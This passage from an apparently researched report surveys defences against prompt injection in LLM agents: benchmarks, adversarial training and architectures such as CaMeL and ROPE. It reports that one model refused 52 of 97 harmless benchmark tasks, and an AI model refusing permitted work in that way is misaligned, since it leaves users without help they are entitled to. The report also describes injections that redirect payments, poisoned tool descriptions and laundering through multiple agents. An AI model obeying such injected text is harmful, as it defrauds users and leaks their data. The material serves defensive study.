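Most later results and several figures in earlier sections depend on the benchmark *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It simulates four environments: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each contains invented data and tools that can read or change it. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, while an attacker plants text in the data to make the agent send money to a different account.

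The benchmark pairs 97 user tasks with attackers' goals from the same environment. The original version had 629 pairs, and a later one has 949. Ordinary code checks what the agent did, such as whether it transferred money. Debenedetti and colleagues chose code over a language model judge because an injection that works on the agent might also work on the judge.

The benchmark reports three numbers:

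- the share of user tasks the agent completes with no attack;
- the share it completes correctly under attack, with no harmful side effects;
- the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal.

An agent that does nothing has a perfect score on the third measure, so the attack success rate means little without the other two.

The standard attack is a fixed text claiming that the agent must do something else before the user's task. In 2024, it succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7 percent of cases when the text had the correct names for the user and the model, and in about 23 percent when either name was wrong. Debenedetti and colleagues intended other researchers to add stronger attacks, including ones designed against a particular defence, but many papers report only the standard one.

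AgentDojo also contains few legitimate instructions, though real documents are full of them. AgentDyn adds helpful instructions from third parties, according to *StepGuard* (2026). A model that ignores all instructions in tool results should do worse on AgentDyn than on AgentDojo.

### Meta-SecAlign: keeping agents useful

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied SecAlign to a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and tested it as an agent. No attack in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded, but the share of tasks the model completed when not under attack fell from 59.8 to 6.2 percent.

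Meta-SecAlign identifies two problems with SecAlign's training data. First, the simulated injections always came at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction it received. On AgentDojo, the last instruction is often the user's request, and the model gave an empty response to it. Meta-SecAlign fixes this by placing about half of the injections at the beginning. Second, the target responses came from an old OpenAI model with a different style, so the model was partly learning to imitate that style. Meta-SecAlign instead uses responses the model itself generated before the training.

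Both changes were necessary. The model completed 15.5 percent of AgentDojo tasks with only one of them and 84.5 percent with both. Responses from GPT-5, a stronger model, didn't work as well as the model's own. With GPT-5's responses, the model completed 57.7 percent of tasks, and attacks succeeded four times as often.

The table includes two commercial models for reference, and all its figures are percentages. WASP tests agents that navigate websites. SEP has about 9,100 general tasks, each with its own injected instruction.

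| Measure | Llama-3.3-70B, undefended | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | 59.8 | 6.2 | 84.5 | 80.4 | 92.8 |
| AgentDojo tasks completed under attack | 43.4 | 7.9 | 79.5 | 79.7 | 90.6 |
| AgentDojo attack success | 14.7 | 0 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| WASP tasks completed, no attack | 62.2 | 45.9 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 59.5 |
| SEP attack success | 99.7 | 12.4 | 4.0 | 52.6 | 74.6 |

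The commercial models may have further defences outside the model, and all the AgentDojo runs used prompt sandwiching, which helps both usefulness and security. The SEP rates are high partly because an attack counted as successful if any of its six versions worked. Still, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro resisted injections far better as agents than when answering ordinary questions about a text.

The defence raised task completion from 59.8 to 84.5 percent, but only on this model. The original model often failed to call a tool or got stuck repeating calls, and the training fixed both problems, though it is unclear why. On three other models, completion fell by 1 to 2 percentage points. On one of these, Qwen3.6-27B, attack success fell from 26.7 to 2.2 percent.

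None of the training examples involved agents or tools, so the model had learned a skill more general than handling AgentDojo. It also improved at rephrasing imperative sentences without carrying them out. In tests by Chen and colleagues, it succeeded 78.9 percent of the time, compared with 19.8 percent for the undefended model.

### How well leading models resist in 2026

The early methods trained models on injections made by pasting one example into another. OpenAI now trains its models against an attacker that learns. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that is rewarded for successful injections, while the models defending against it are rewarded for resisting them and finishing their tasks. As each side improves, training gets harder for the other. OpenAI used the resulting attacks to train GPT-5.6.

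The effect is clearest with attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, a severe form of the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured. GPT-5.1, which was trained on the instruction hierarchy but not against this attacker, resisted 5.2 percent of these attacks, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9 percent.

Wallace and colleagues also replayed the attacks that people had written for a public competition in 2025, and none worked on GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same scenarios and could try them on the model first, fewer than 4 percent succeeded. The hardest tests used GPT-Red's strongest attacks and kinds of task that GPT-5.6 hadn't trained on. Across these tests, the model resisted between just over 50 percent and 89 percent of the attacks.

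Anthropic's models have improved too. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 5.5 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0 percent against its successor, Opus 5. As a browser agent, Opus 5 withstood every attack in 129 scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on its external benchmark for indirect injection. The two companies' figures aren't comparable because the attackers, tasks and numbers of attempts differ.

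Results for a single model can also vary with the setting. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1 percent. Someone who can send the invoice assistant one email can usually send 200, so the single-attempt rate understates the risk from a persistent attacker.

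### Whether better instruction-following makes models easier to inject

An injection is an instruction, so a model that follows instructions better might also follow injections better. Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weak models often followed the injection but failed to complete the attacker's task. In those cases, greater ability makes an attack more harmful without making the model more likely to follow the injection.

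In Meta-SecAlign, Chen and colleagues compared three undefended Llama models. The model that followed instructions best had the highest attack success rate on every benchmark they included. They had to assume that Meta had trained all three in similar ways, because they couldn't afford to train matched models themselves.

Some newer, more capable commercial models resist attacks well. GPT-5 and GPT-4o completed about the same share of AgentDojo tasks, but attacks succeeded 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-5 and 20.4 percent against GPT-4o. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, attack success rates ranged from 0.4 to 49.7 percent, and some of the most capable models were at the low end. But on SEP, GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o, with 52.6 percent against 37.4 percent.

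These results are consistent if greater capability makes a model more vulnerable by default but training against injection can more than offset this, at least in the situations the training covers. Chen and colleagues' results support this explanation, because defensive training reduced attack success on all three of their Llama models, including the most capable. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable model is either safer or more dangerous, and has to look for results on tasks similar to their own.

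### A tendency, not a guarantee

The main objection to all these methods is that they train the model to separate instructions from data but can't guarantee that it will. StruQ's filter is ordinary code and removes reserved tokens every time, but the model can still follow an instruction in the data that remains. Against the GCG attack, Meta-SecAlign's 70-billion-parameter model failed 47.1 percent of the time, compared with 98.1 percent for the undefended model and 53.8 percent for SecAlign. That attack needs the model's weights, which are public in this case but not for most commercial models. Other adaptive attacks don't need them, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their model is also vulnerable to those. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

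Testing can't close this gap. Opus 5 withstood all 129 browser scenarios, but even if those were a random sample of what it will face, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Real attackers also don't choose their scenarios at random.

The argument for training is that it reduces the risk while adding almost nothing to the cost of running the model. Meta-SecAlign's largest model took seven hours to train on eight graphics processors, and the defence adds no computation when the model runs. Yu and colleagues' two-part filter for tool results needs extra model calls and reduced the number of tasks one agent completed by nearly half. A company that buys access to a commercial model gets the provider's training without doing any of its own. Training also doesn't interfere with other defences, and both Wallace's and Chen's groups present it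 as something to combine with them.

Both arguments are sound, and how much each matters depends on the task. If 1,000 hostile emails reached the invoice assistant and AgentDojo's rates for Qwen3.6-27B applied, the undefended model would follow the instructions in 267 of them and the trained model in 22. The company can probably tolerate 22 bad summaries if the assistant only writes summaries, but 22 is far too many if it can send payments without approval.

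## Designing the application so that untrusted content cannot choose actions

Training makes the invoice assistant less likely to obey a hostile email, but the assistant will still obey some, so the designs in this section limit what happens when it does. In the strictest designs, the application fixes its possible actions before any model reads the email, much as a database parses a prepared statement before it receives the data. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, state the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so their designs restrict what an agent can do.

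### The dual-model pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the assistant into two models and a controller. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The controller is ordinary software that carries out the privileged model's actions and stores untrusted text under variable names. If the employee asks for a summary of the latest email, the process is as follows:

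1. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email. The controller stores the text as `$VAR1` and gives the privileged model only that name.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller puts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the reply as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to display `$VAR2`, and the controller shows the summary to the employee.

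The model that can call tools never reads the email or the summary. The quarantined model may follow a command hidden in the email, but it can only write a bad summary.

A bad summary could still persuade the employee to paste private data into a website. It could also contain a link or image whose address leaks data, so Willison would let the application show links and images only from approved sites. The design also fails if a programming mistake passes untrusted text to the privileged model. Willison called his solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use.

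### Typed outputs as a barrier

The privileged model sometimes needs to know something about the email, such as whether it contains an invoice. Willison makes an exception for this and lets the quarantined model choose from a fixed list of categories, as long as the controller checks that the reply is exactly one of them before passing it on. A schema with an `enum` can make that check, which limits what an attacker can communicate to the model that has the tools.

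If the schema allows $n$ different replies, an attacker who completely controls the quarantined model can send at most $\log_2 n$ bits per reply.

| What the quarantined model can return | Possible replies | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| "Invoice", "reminder", "question" or "other" | 4 | 2 bits |
| An amount in whole cents, up to 10,000 euros | 1,000,000 | About 20 bits |
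| Any 140 characters from a set of 95 | 95¹⁴⁰ | About 920 bits |

Two bits are too few to hold a sentence, so the email's author can get an invoice classified as a reminder, or inflate the amount, but can't give the privileged model an instruction. An account number is less safe because the pattern in the payment schema allows up to 30 letters and digits of the sender's choice, enough for a few words run together. The controller should therefore keep the account number in a variable and not show it to the privileged model.

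Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use the same barrier in several case studies. In one, an agent collects a month's invoices for the accounting department, and a separate model reads each file and returns only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can still get a poisoned file included, but could have done that by writing an invoice. In another, a coding assistant needs outside documentation, which a quarantined model converts into a strictly formatted description of the available functions, with each name limited to, for example, 30 characters. As a result, the assistant loses the explanations and code examples that make documentation useful.

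Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built a looser version, *AGENTSYS*. Before each tool call, the main agent declares which fields and types it wants back. A worker model reads the raw result and returns those fields as JSON. But the code between the agent and the worker checks only that the reply is readable JSON, not that it matches the declaration, and a text field can still contain an attacker's words.

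On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, isolation alone reduced the attack success rate from 30.7 to 2.2 percent, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 63.5 to 56.1 percent. Wen and colleagues then added a model that checks the workers' own tool calls and another that removes instructions from suspicious results. Attack success fell to 0.8 percent, and task completion rose to 64.4 percent. Because text fields remain open, these results do not guarantee protection.

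### CaMeL: a plan in code, with labels and rules

The dual-model pattern stops untrusted content from choosing actions, but that content can still supply the values used in them. If the quarantined model takes an account number from an email, the privileged model passes it to the payment tool without seeing it. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, adds checks on such values. Willison, who proposed the dual-model pattern, welcomed CaMeL as a fix for a flaw in it.

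Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how CaMeL works. Applied to the invoice, the steps would be roughly these:

1. A planning model receives the employee's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a program in Python. At this point no model has read the email. The program might look like this simplified version:

```python
email = get_latest_email(supplier="SUP-004417")
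kind = read(email, options=["invoice", "reminder", "question", "other"])
if kind == "invoice":
    amount = read(email, type="number")
    account = read(email, type="account_number")
    draft_payment(supplier="SUP-004417", account=account,
                  amount=amount, currency="EUR")
```

2. A custom interpreter runs the program. Each `read` sends the email to a quarantined model without tools, and the reply becomes a variable that the planning model never sees.
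3. The interpreter labels every value with its origin and tracks which other values depend on it. The supplier's number comes from the employee, but the amount and the account come from the email.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a rule for that tool.

*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) summarises CaMeL's rule for AgentDojo's payment tool: the recipient must come only from the user and must be allowed to see all the payment details. The interpreter would therefore block the invoice payment, because the account came from the email. Without a rule, it would draft a payment to whatever account the email gave.

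The fixed program ensures what Peters-Gill and colleagues call control-flow integrity, meaning that untrusted text can't add steps to the program. The text can still influence which existing steps run, an effect called branch steering. For example, the program would skip the payment if the quarantined model classified an email as a question.

The labels can also be wrong. Peters-Gill and colleagues report a finding by Garby and others that CaMeL's interpreter can miss dependencies. Suppose a program sets `approved` to true and changes it to false only if the email mentions a dispute. If the email doesn't mention one, the change never runs, so `approved` keeps its trusted label even though its value depended on the email.

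### A catalogue of six patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns, including the dual-model pattern and the approach behind CaMeL.

| Pattern | How it works | What untrusted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from predefined actions and never reads their results | Nothing through the results, because no model reads them |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any results | Change the values in those calls, such as the body of an email |
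| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, and the application combines the answers | Falsify the answer about its own document |
| Dual model | The model with tools handles untrusted text only as variables | Change what the variables contain |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Change the values that the program handles |
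| Context minimisation | The application deletes text from the context once the model has used it | Influence the step that used the text |

Context minimisation mainly protects against malicious instructions in the user's prompt. For example, a car dealer's chatbot might turn a customer's message into a database query, then delete the message before writing its reply, so the customer can't use the message to manipulate the chatbot into offering a discount.

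A fixed plan protects less when its tools are powerful. In one case study, an assistant that organises files commits to using only the commands for finding and moving them. An injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. For this task, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues prefer to process each file with a separate, isolated model whose reply is strictly limited. They also recommend combining patterns and building agents for specific applications whose trusted and untrusted parts are clear.

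### Adding an isolated planner to an ordinary agent

CaMeL replaces the way an agent works. Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, instead keep an ordinary agent, which reads everything, and add a planner that sees only the user's request and the tool definitions. The planner lists the calls that the task should need. Whenever the agent proposes a call, ordinary code compares it with the list:

- If the tool and its values match an entry, the call goes ahead.
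- If the tool isn't on the list, the code blocks the call.
- If the tool is on the list but the values differ, another model judges whether the difference is harmless, such as "lastweek" instead of "last_week".

Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard with DeepSeek-V3.2 on InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 attack cases. Attack success fell from 72.8 percent to zero. The starting rate was artificially high because they had told the agent to obey any command in a tool's result. Attack success was also zero without the second model, but the false-positive rate was 27 percent on one half of the benchmark and 38 percent on the other. Adding the second model lowered the overall false-positive rate to 1.49 percent. PlanGuard adds up to two kinds of model call, for planning and judging, but Gong and Deng didn't measure the extra time or tokens.

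The benchmark lists 62 attacker tools separately from its 17 user tools, so most of its attacks probably need a tool that isn't in the plan. Attacks that change a value are harder to stop. Gong and Deng acknowledge that for a request such as "Pay the bill in the email", the planner can confirm that a payment is expected but has no correct amount or account to compare against.

PlanGuard's planner also reads the tool definitions, so a poisoned definition could corrupt the plan. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice Before You Act*, address this with a defence called Tool-Guard. In their example, the description of an account-backup tool contains an instruction to email the account details to an outside address before making any transfer, and the agent misuses a legitimate email tool to do so.

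Tool-Guard has a model check each proposed call before it runs. The call must fit the user's request, and its values must come from that request or from earlier results. The checking model doesn't see the tool descriptions. If a call fails the check, Tool-Guard moves that call's tool to a separate list and then runs the planner twice at each step, once with each list. In the example, the email tool moves to the new list. The planner can still use the email tool, but it no longer reads the backup tool's description when deciding whether to do so.

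On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, Tool-Guard reduced attack success from 10.3 percent to zero. Against descriptions optimised by an automated search to evade the checks, it reduced attack success from 15.5 to 2.1 percent. The defence used 1.45 times as many tokens as an undefended agent and took about 3.7 times as long. In a test with GPT-4o, the checks alone stopped as many attacks as the full system, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 72.2 to 55.7 percent. The main benefit of separating the tools is therefore keeping the agent useful.

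Tool-Guard gives weaker assurance than CaMeL against untrusted content because it relies on a model to detect a bad call. All the tools are in one list at the start of a task, so the planner reads any poisoned description at least once.

### What CaMeL costs, and what happens with several agents

CaMeL's protection can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. In Wen and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, no attack succeeded against it, but task completion fell from 63.5 to 30.0 percent. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested it on AgentDyn, whose tasks require agents to revise their plans. CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks with any of four models. Newer models might do better, since none of these is recent and writing a complete program in advance is demanding.

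Peters-Gill and colleagues included newer models in a study of systems where one agent delegates work to others. They first showed that running CaMeL in every agent isn't enough. In their demonstration, a coordinating agent got a list of job applicants from a database agent and asked a notification agent to send a colleague a summary. An instruction hidden in the database passed through the database agent and the coordinating agent as data. The coordinating agent included it in its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request. The notification agent's planner then added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. The researchers call this boundary laundering.

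Their extension, multi-CaMeL, divides each message between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so such data has to be passed in the variables, along with its labels. The receiving planner can use the variables by name but can't read their contents.

They tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides each environment's tools among two to four specialised agents. Each model faced 949 attack cases, and none succeeded against multi-CaMeL. The table gives the other results in percent.

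| Model | Tasks completed: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL | Attack success: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1 | 53.6 | 52.6 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 24.7 | 36.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3 | 42.3 | 26.8 | 24.6 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8 | 13.4 | 7.2 | 2.1 | 0.0 |

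Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks. It completed 91.1 percent of the other 45 without CaMeL and 84.4 percent with either version of CaMeL.

Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the performance loss as modest for the strongest models. That is fair for Fable 5 on the tasks it accepted, but GPT-5.5 lost more than 20 percentage points. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Fable 5 had the larger drop. With multi-CaMeL, it fell from 88.4 to 67.9 percent, while GPT-5.5 fell from 87.5 to 79.5 percent.

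The security benefit also varies. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so the benchmark shows CaMeL's drawbacks but no security benefit for that model. However, the attacks weren't adaptive. Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran CaMeL without any rules on values, so the lost tasks come from the fixed programs and the separation of data. Rules that block suspicious payments could reduce task completion further.

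### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined happened because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data. For example, if the supplier writes that the invoice is on a website, the program above has no step for fetching it, while an ordinary agent would add one.

Xiang and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to plot last week's sales. Its plan calls a billing service, which returns an error saying the address is out of date. A useful agent would look up the new address, but one with a fixed plan can only repeat the failed call. The planner could include a branch for this error, but it can't predict every error, and each added branch gives an attacker another path to choose from.

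Benchmarks can hide this problem. According to Xiang and colleagues, only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or security rules. This may help explain why CaMeL completed some tasks on AgentDojo but none on AgentDyn.

Fixed programs can also keep running after something has gone wrong. In several AssetOpsBench runs, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones. The coordinating agent's program used the substitute data without checking it, because the planner had written the program before the reply arrived.

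### Wrong values and the work of writing rules

A correct plan can contain a wrong value, and a rule that checks where values came from catches only some of these cases. Xiang and colleagues show that CaMeL's payment rule can be too strict or too lenient. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill from a particular email address, the rule blocks the payment when the recipient's details are in the email, even if they are genuine. If the user instead asks the agent to pay Joe back for flowers, the agent might look up the price online. A poisoned page could inflate the amount, and the rule would allow the payment because it checks only the recipient.

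The company could write a stricter rule for amounts, but it would block ordinary work because invoice amounts normally come from the supplier. The company could also require the account to match the one in its own records.

Someone has to write such rules for every tool that can do harm. The planner also needs to know the format of each tool's results, because it writes the code that handles them before it sees any. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this information to the tool descriptions in both of their benchmarks. They consider it a modest task that a developer does once for each set of tools. It could be a lot of work for a company that uses many outside MCP servers, since few popular servers declare an output schema.

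### Tasks that must take instructions from outside text

Some requests deliberately leave decisions to outside text, as when an employee asks the assistant to follow a colleague's emailed instructions.

Xiang and colleagues propose separating the recognition of instructions from the decision to follow them. The model first lists the instructions it intends to follow, and ordinary code traces each one to its source by comparing the text. The application then handles outside instructions in one of three ways:

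- It blocks them all.
- It asks the user to approve each one, or each one of a sensitive kind.
- It limits how often it asks. Before opening a source, the agent predicts whether that source should contain instructions, and the application rejects any it didn't expect. An installation guide should contain some, for example. For other changes to the plan, a judging model sees a structured record of the task and the proposed change, but never the raw outside text.

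This position paper presents no experiments on the proposal. The method depends on the model faithfully listing the instructions it intends to follow, which an attacker could try to prevent. Xiang and colleagues also think that, in many settings, an agent that finds a malicious instruction in a document probably shouldn't trust the facts there.

ROPE, a system that Ma and colleagues propose and test, lets the agent change its plan but restricts where sensitive values, such as a payment's recipient, can come from. Before the task starts, a routing model reads only the user's request and other trusted information. For each sensitive value, it keeps a default rule or selects another from a short list. A rule might require the value to appear in the request, in a message from an authenticated sender whom the user named, or in the user's own records. During the task, ordinary code labels each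 piece of text using information from the platform, such as the verified sender of an email. When the agent tries to change or send something, the code checks that each value under such a rule appears in full in a permitted source.

If the employee asks the assistant to pay an invoice using the account on file, a suitable rule would accept only an account from the company's records. If the employee says to use the bank details in the supplier's email, the rule could accept an account from any message sent from the supplier's verified address. An impostor's message from a different address would fail the check.

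On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, ROPE reduced attack success from 49.6 to 0.3 percent, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack also fell, from 46.7 to 36.7 percent. The best of the other defences with low attack success completed 18.3 percent of these tasks. Attacks optimised against ROPE by an automated search had almost no additional effect.

Hiding data can itself cause harm. In one comparison, a user asked the agent to send some SSH keys to Alice Miller, whose address was in the inbox. A defence called PFI hid the address from the planner, which made one up and sent the keys there. With ROPE, the agent could read the address and completed the task.

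ROPE doesn't solve the hardest requests, in which the user lets an outside message determine the action. AgentDyn has only eight of these, including three that none of the four models completed. All the defences did poorly on this group. ROPE also relies on trustworthy tool definitions and a complete list of sensitive values. Claude Opus 4.8 drafted that list and the default rules for the tests, which saved work, but the researchers still had to review them.

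ROPE's guarantee covers only the origin of a value. An injection can still lead the agent to choose the wrong value from a permitted source, and some values, such as the wording of an email, can come from any source. If the employee has told the assistant to use the bank details in the supplier's email, and a thief takes over the supplier's mailbox, the thief's account number passes the check.

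## Checking claims against an independent source

A thief's account number can pass every defence described so far, because it matches the payment schema's pattern, contains no commands and fits a plan that includes a payment. The application needs information from a source other than the email to check whether the account belongs to the supplier.

A verification source provides information for checking a claim and is separate from the source that supplied the claim. For the invoice, the natural choice is the company's supplier register, which has the account number the company has been paying. A verification server is a verification source that runs as its own service. For example, an MCP server could have a tool that takes a supplier and an account number and returns whether they match.

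Product listings use the term "verification" loosely. *Verification MCP*, a listing in Glama's directory of MCP servers, describes a service that looks up claims in Wikipedia, Wikidata and Crossref (a registry of academic publications) and returns "supported", "contradicted" or "mixed". This is independent verification unless the claim came from one of those sources. Another Glama listing, *Fact-Checker MCP Server*, describes a service in which a small language model, Claude Haiku, gives the verdict with or without material from the web. Without it, the service compares the claim only with what Haiku learned in training. The service also reuses stored verdicts for claims with the same meaning, so a wrong verdict can affect later checks.

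Neither service could verify the invoice, because suppliers' bank accounts aren't in Wikipedia or, normally, in a model's training data. A developer has to find out what a verification server compares claims with before relying on it.

### Checking the account number

For the invoice, a check has four steps:

1. The application selects the claim that the account in the draft payment belongs to supplier SUP-004417.
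2. Ordinary code looks up that supplier in the company's register, which the email's sender can't change.
3. The code compares the two account numbers.
4. If they match, the payment goes to the employee for normal approval. If they differ, the code holds the payment and shows the employee both numbers.

The first step is harder when the claims are in prose. In OpenAI's guide to building a fact-checker, a language model breaks a text into up to eight short factual claims. Each must be concrete, such as a date, a number or a statement about a named company, and checkable against outside sources. That suits a news article, but a model extracting claims from a hostile email might leave out the one that matters, whereas code can read the account number directly from the payment call.

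The second step fails if the verifier has only the evidence that misled the agent. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) tested verifiers on tool outputs that left out important disclosures. In one case, a search tool reported finding 20 documents from 1920, and the verifier judged the agent's answer to be supported because it matched that output. The study counts this as a false acceptance. When the verifiers received the disclosures, they reversed their judgments in most cases, because they had been able to do the comparison but had lacked the information.

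Fetching the same page again has a similar weakness. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) lists five ways to check an agent's work, including opening every web page that the agent cites. This exposes invented citations, but a page with a false account number will normally show the same number the second time. The paper also lists querying an independent source as a separate method. If an agent reports that a share closed at $150 and a separate financial service gives $148.50, the application flags the difference.

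A comparison needs a rule for how much difference is acceptable. Account numbers must match exactly, but two uncompromised services may round a price differently or record it at different times.

Code is more dependable than a model for comparisons that a developer can define exactly. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) tested two model verifiers on files of evidence about computer networks. The researchers altered 24 files to give each one visible defect of four possible kinds, such as an outdated snapshot or an observation that a later one contradicted. Both verifiers accepted all 24, while a short set of fixed rules rejected them all and accepted the six clean files. The researchers had written the rules for exactly those four kinds of defect, so the result doesn't show that rules would catch other kinds.

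*Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes making such comparisons part of the protocol agents use to communicate. An agent would attach a typed claim to each important output. For measurements and citations, the verdict would depend only on the claim and the source, with no model as judge, and anyone could repeat the check later. Kadaboina exhaustively checked 38,563 possible states of the protocol's design and found no violations of its rules. This is good evidence that the protocol handles claims consistently, but it can't show that the sources are accurate.

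### When the sources disagree

A mismatch with the register doesn't prove fraud, because a supplier that really has changed banks will also have a number that differs from the one on file. An application that always used the number on file would send the supplier's money to a closed account after a real change, and one that always used the newer number would pay a thief who supplied a false one. So a mismatch should lead to a further check.

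The FBI (2024) advises people to verify requests to change account information through a secondary channel. If a company receives such a request by email from a supplier, it could call the supplier using a phone number it already had. A number from the email wouldn't help, because the person who sent the request may also have supplied the number.

Banks offer another check. Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) describes a service that banks must provide for transfers in euros. The payer's bank asks the payee's bank whether the name and account belong together, and receives one of four answers:

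| Answer | What it would mean for the invoice |
|---|---|
| Match | The account is in the supplier's name |
| Close match | The names are similar, and the payer sees the name on the account |
| No match | The account is in another name |
| Verification not possible | The check has provided no evidence either way |

This would expose a thief whose account is in another name, but not one who had opened an account in the supplier's name. A match also doesn't show that the company owes the money. The application needs a rule for the fourth answer, "verification not possible", because if it treats that answer as permission to continue, an attacker only has to stop the check from completing.

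### When two sources count as one

Suppose the company also has an accounting program that copies the supplier register every night. The two systems will have the same account numbers, including any that a clerk entered from a fraudulent letter, so they count as one source for checking an account number even though they are separate programs.

*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) has a model test whether sources are independent by tracing each one to its "evidence root", the place its support for a claim ultimately comes from. Reposts of an article share a root, as do two reports based on the same press release and repeated queries to the same dataset. Two reporters who separately gather information about the same event have different roots, because each can catch the other's mistakes. A page that only summarises other reports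 adds no new root.

Language models don't reliably make this distinction on their own. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, showed four models 80 false claims about invented people. Because the people didn't exist, the models had almost no evidence besides the reports in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of false claims each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies, with a note that they are one source | Three differently worded reports |
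|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 74 | 34 |
| phi4 14B | 21 | 90 | 82 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 79 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 0 | 100 |

For the two small models, three copies were far more convincing than one report, and a note identifying them as copies made no significant difference. Part of the effect came from the outlets' names. When all three copies came from a single outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note completely when the copies were identical, but still accepted 36 percent of the claims when the note described three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost everything after a single report, so copies could barely raise its acceptance rate.

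News outlets often publish near copies of the same article, so matching reports may not be independent even when no attacker is involved. In a sample of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019, Metales and colleagues found that 18.9 percent had a near copy at another outlet. Most of the copies they examined came from news agencies, shared ownership or syndication.

One defence is to group copied reports and show the model only one from each group. In a test on 15,084 real articles with inserted claims, phi4 accepted 57 to 67 percent of the false claims without the defence. With it, phi4 accepted 9 percent when the attacker used plain copies, 14 percent when a language model had reworded them, and 34 percent when the rewrites also contained invented details. The defence also reduced the share of true claims accepted, by only 2.4 percentage points for phi4 but by 10 points for Llama.

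Grouping depends on recognising copies, but simple text matching missed all 200 rewrites from each of three language models. Metales and colleagues therefore added a second test, which measures how many of the people, places and organisations in a report are missing from an earlier, similar one. The second test separated the models' rewrites from independent reports very well but identified only 17 percent of the real articles that drew on a shared source. Both tests would fail if several outlets agreed on a lie without copying one another, and the researchers have no solution to this problem.

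*EchoSpec* (2026) cites evidence that research agents treat paraphrased copies of a false claim as independent sources. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) examined rules for deciding what agents may add to a shared memory. Rules based on agreement, consistency or source authority could all admit a falsehood, and a second source could help a falsehood get in even if that source was a perfect copy of the first.

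Asking another agent may not provide a second source either. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) points out that agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Two copies of the invoice assistant that read the same email are likely to extract the same account number, so their agreement shows only that they read it the same way.

### Weighting sources by accuracy

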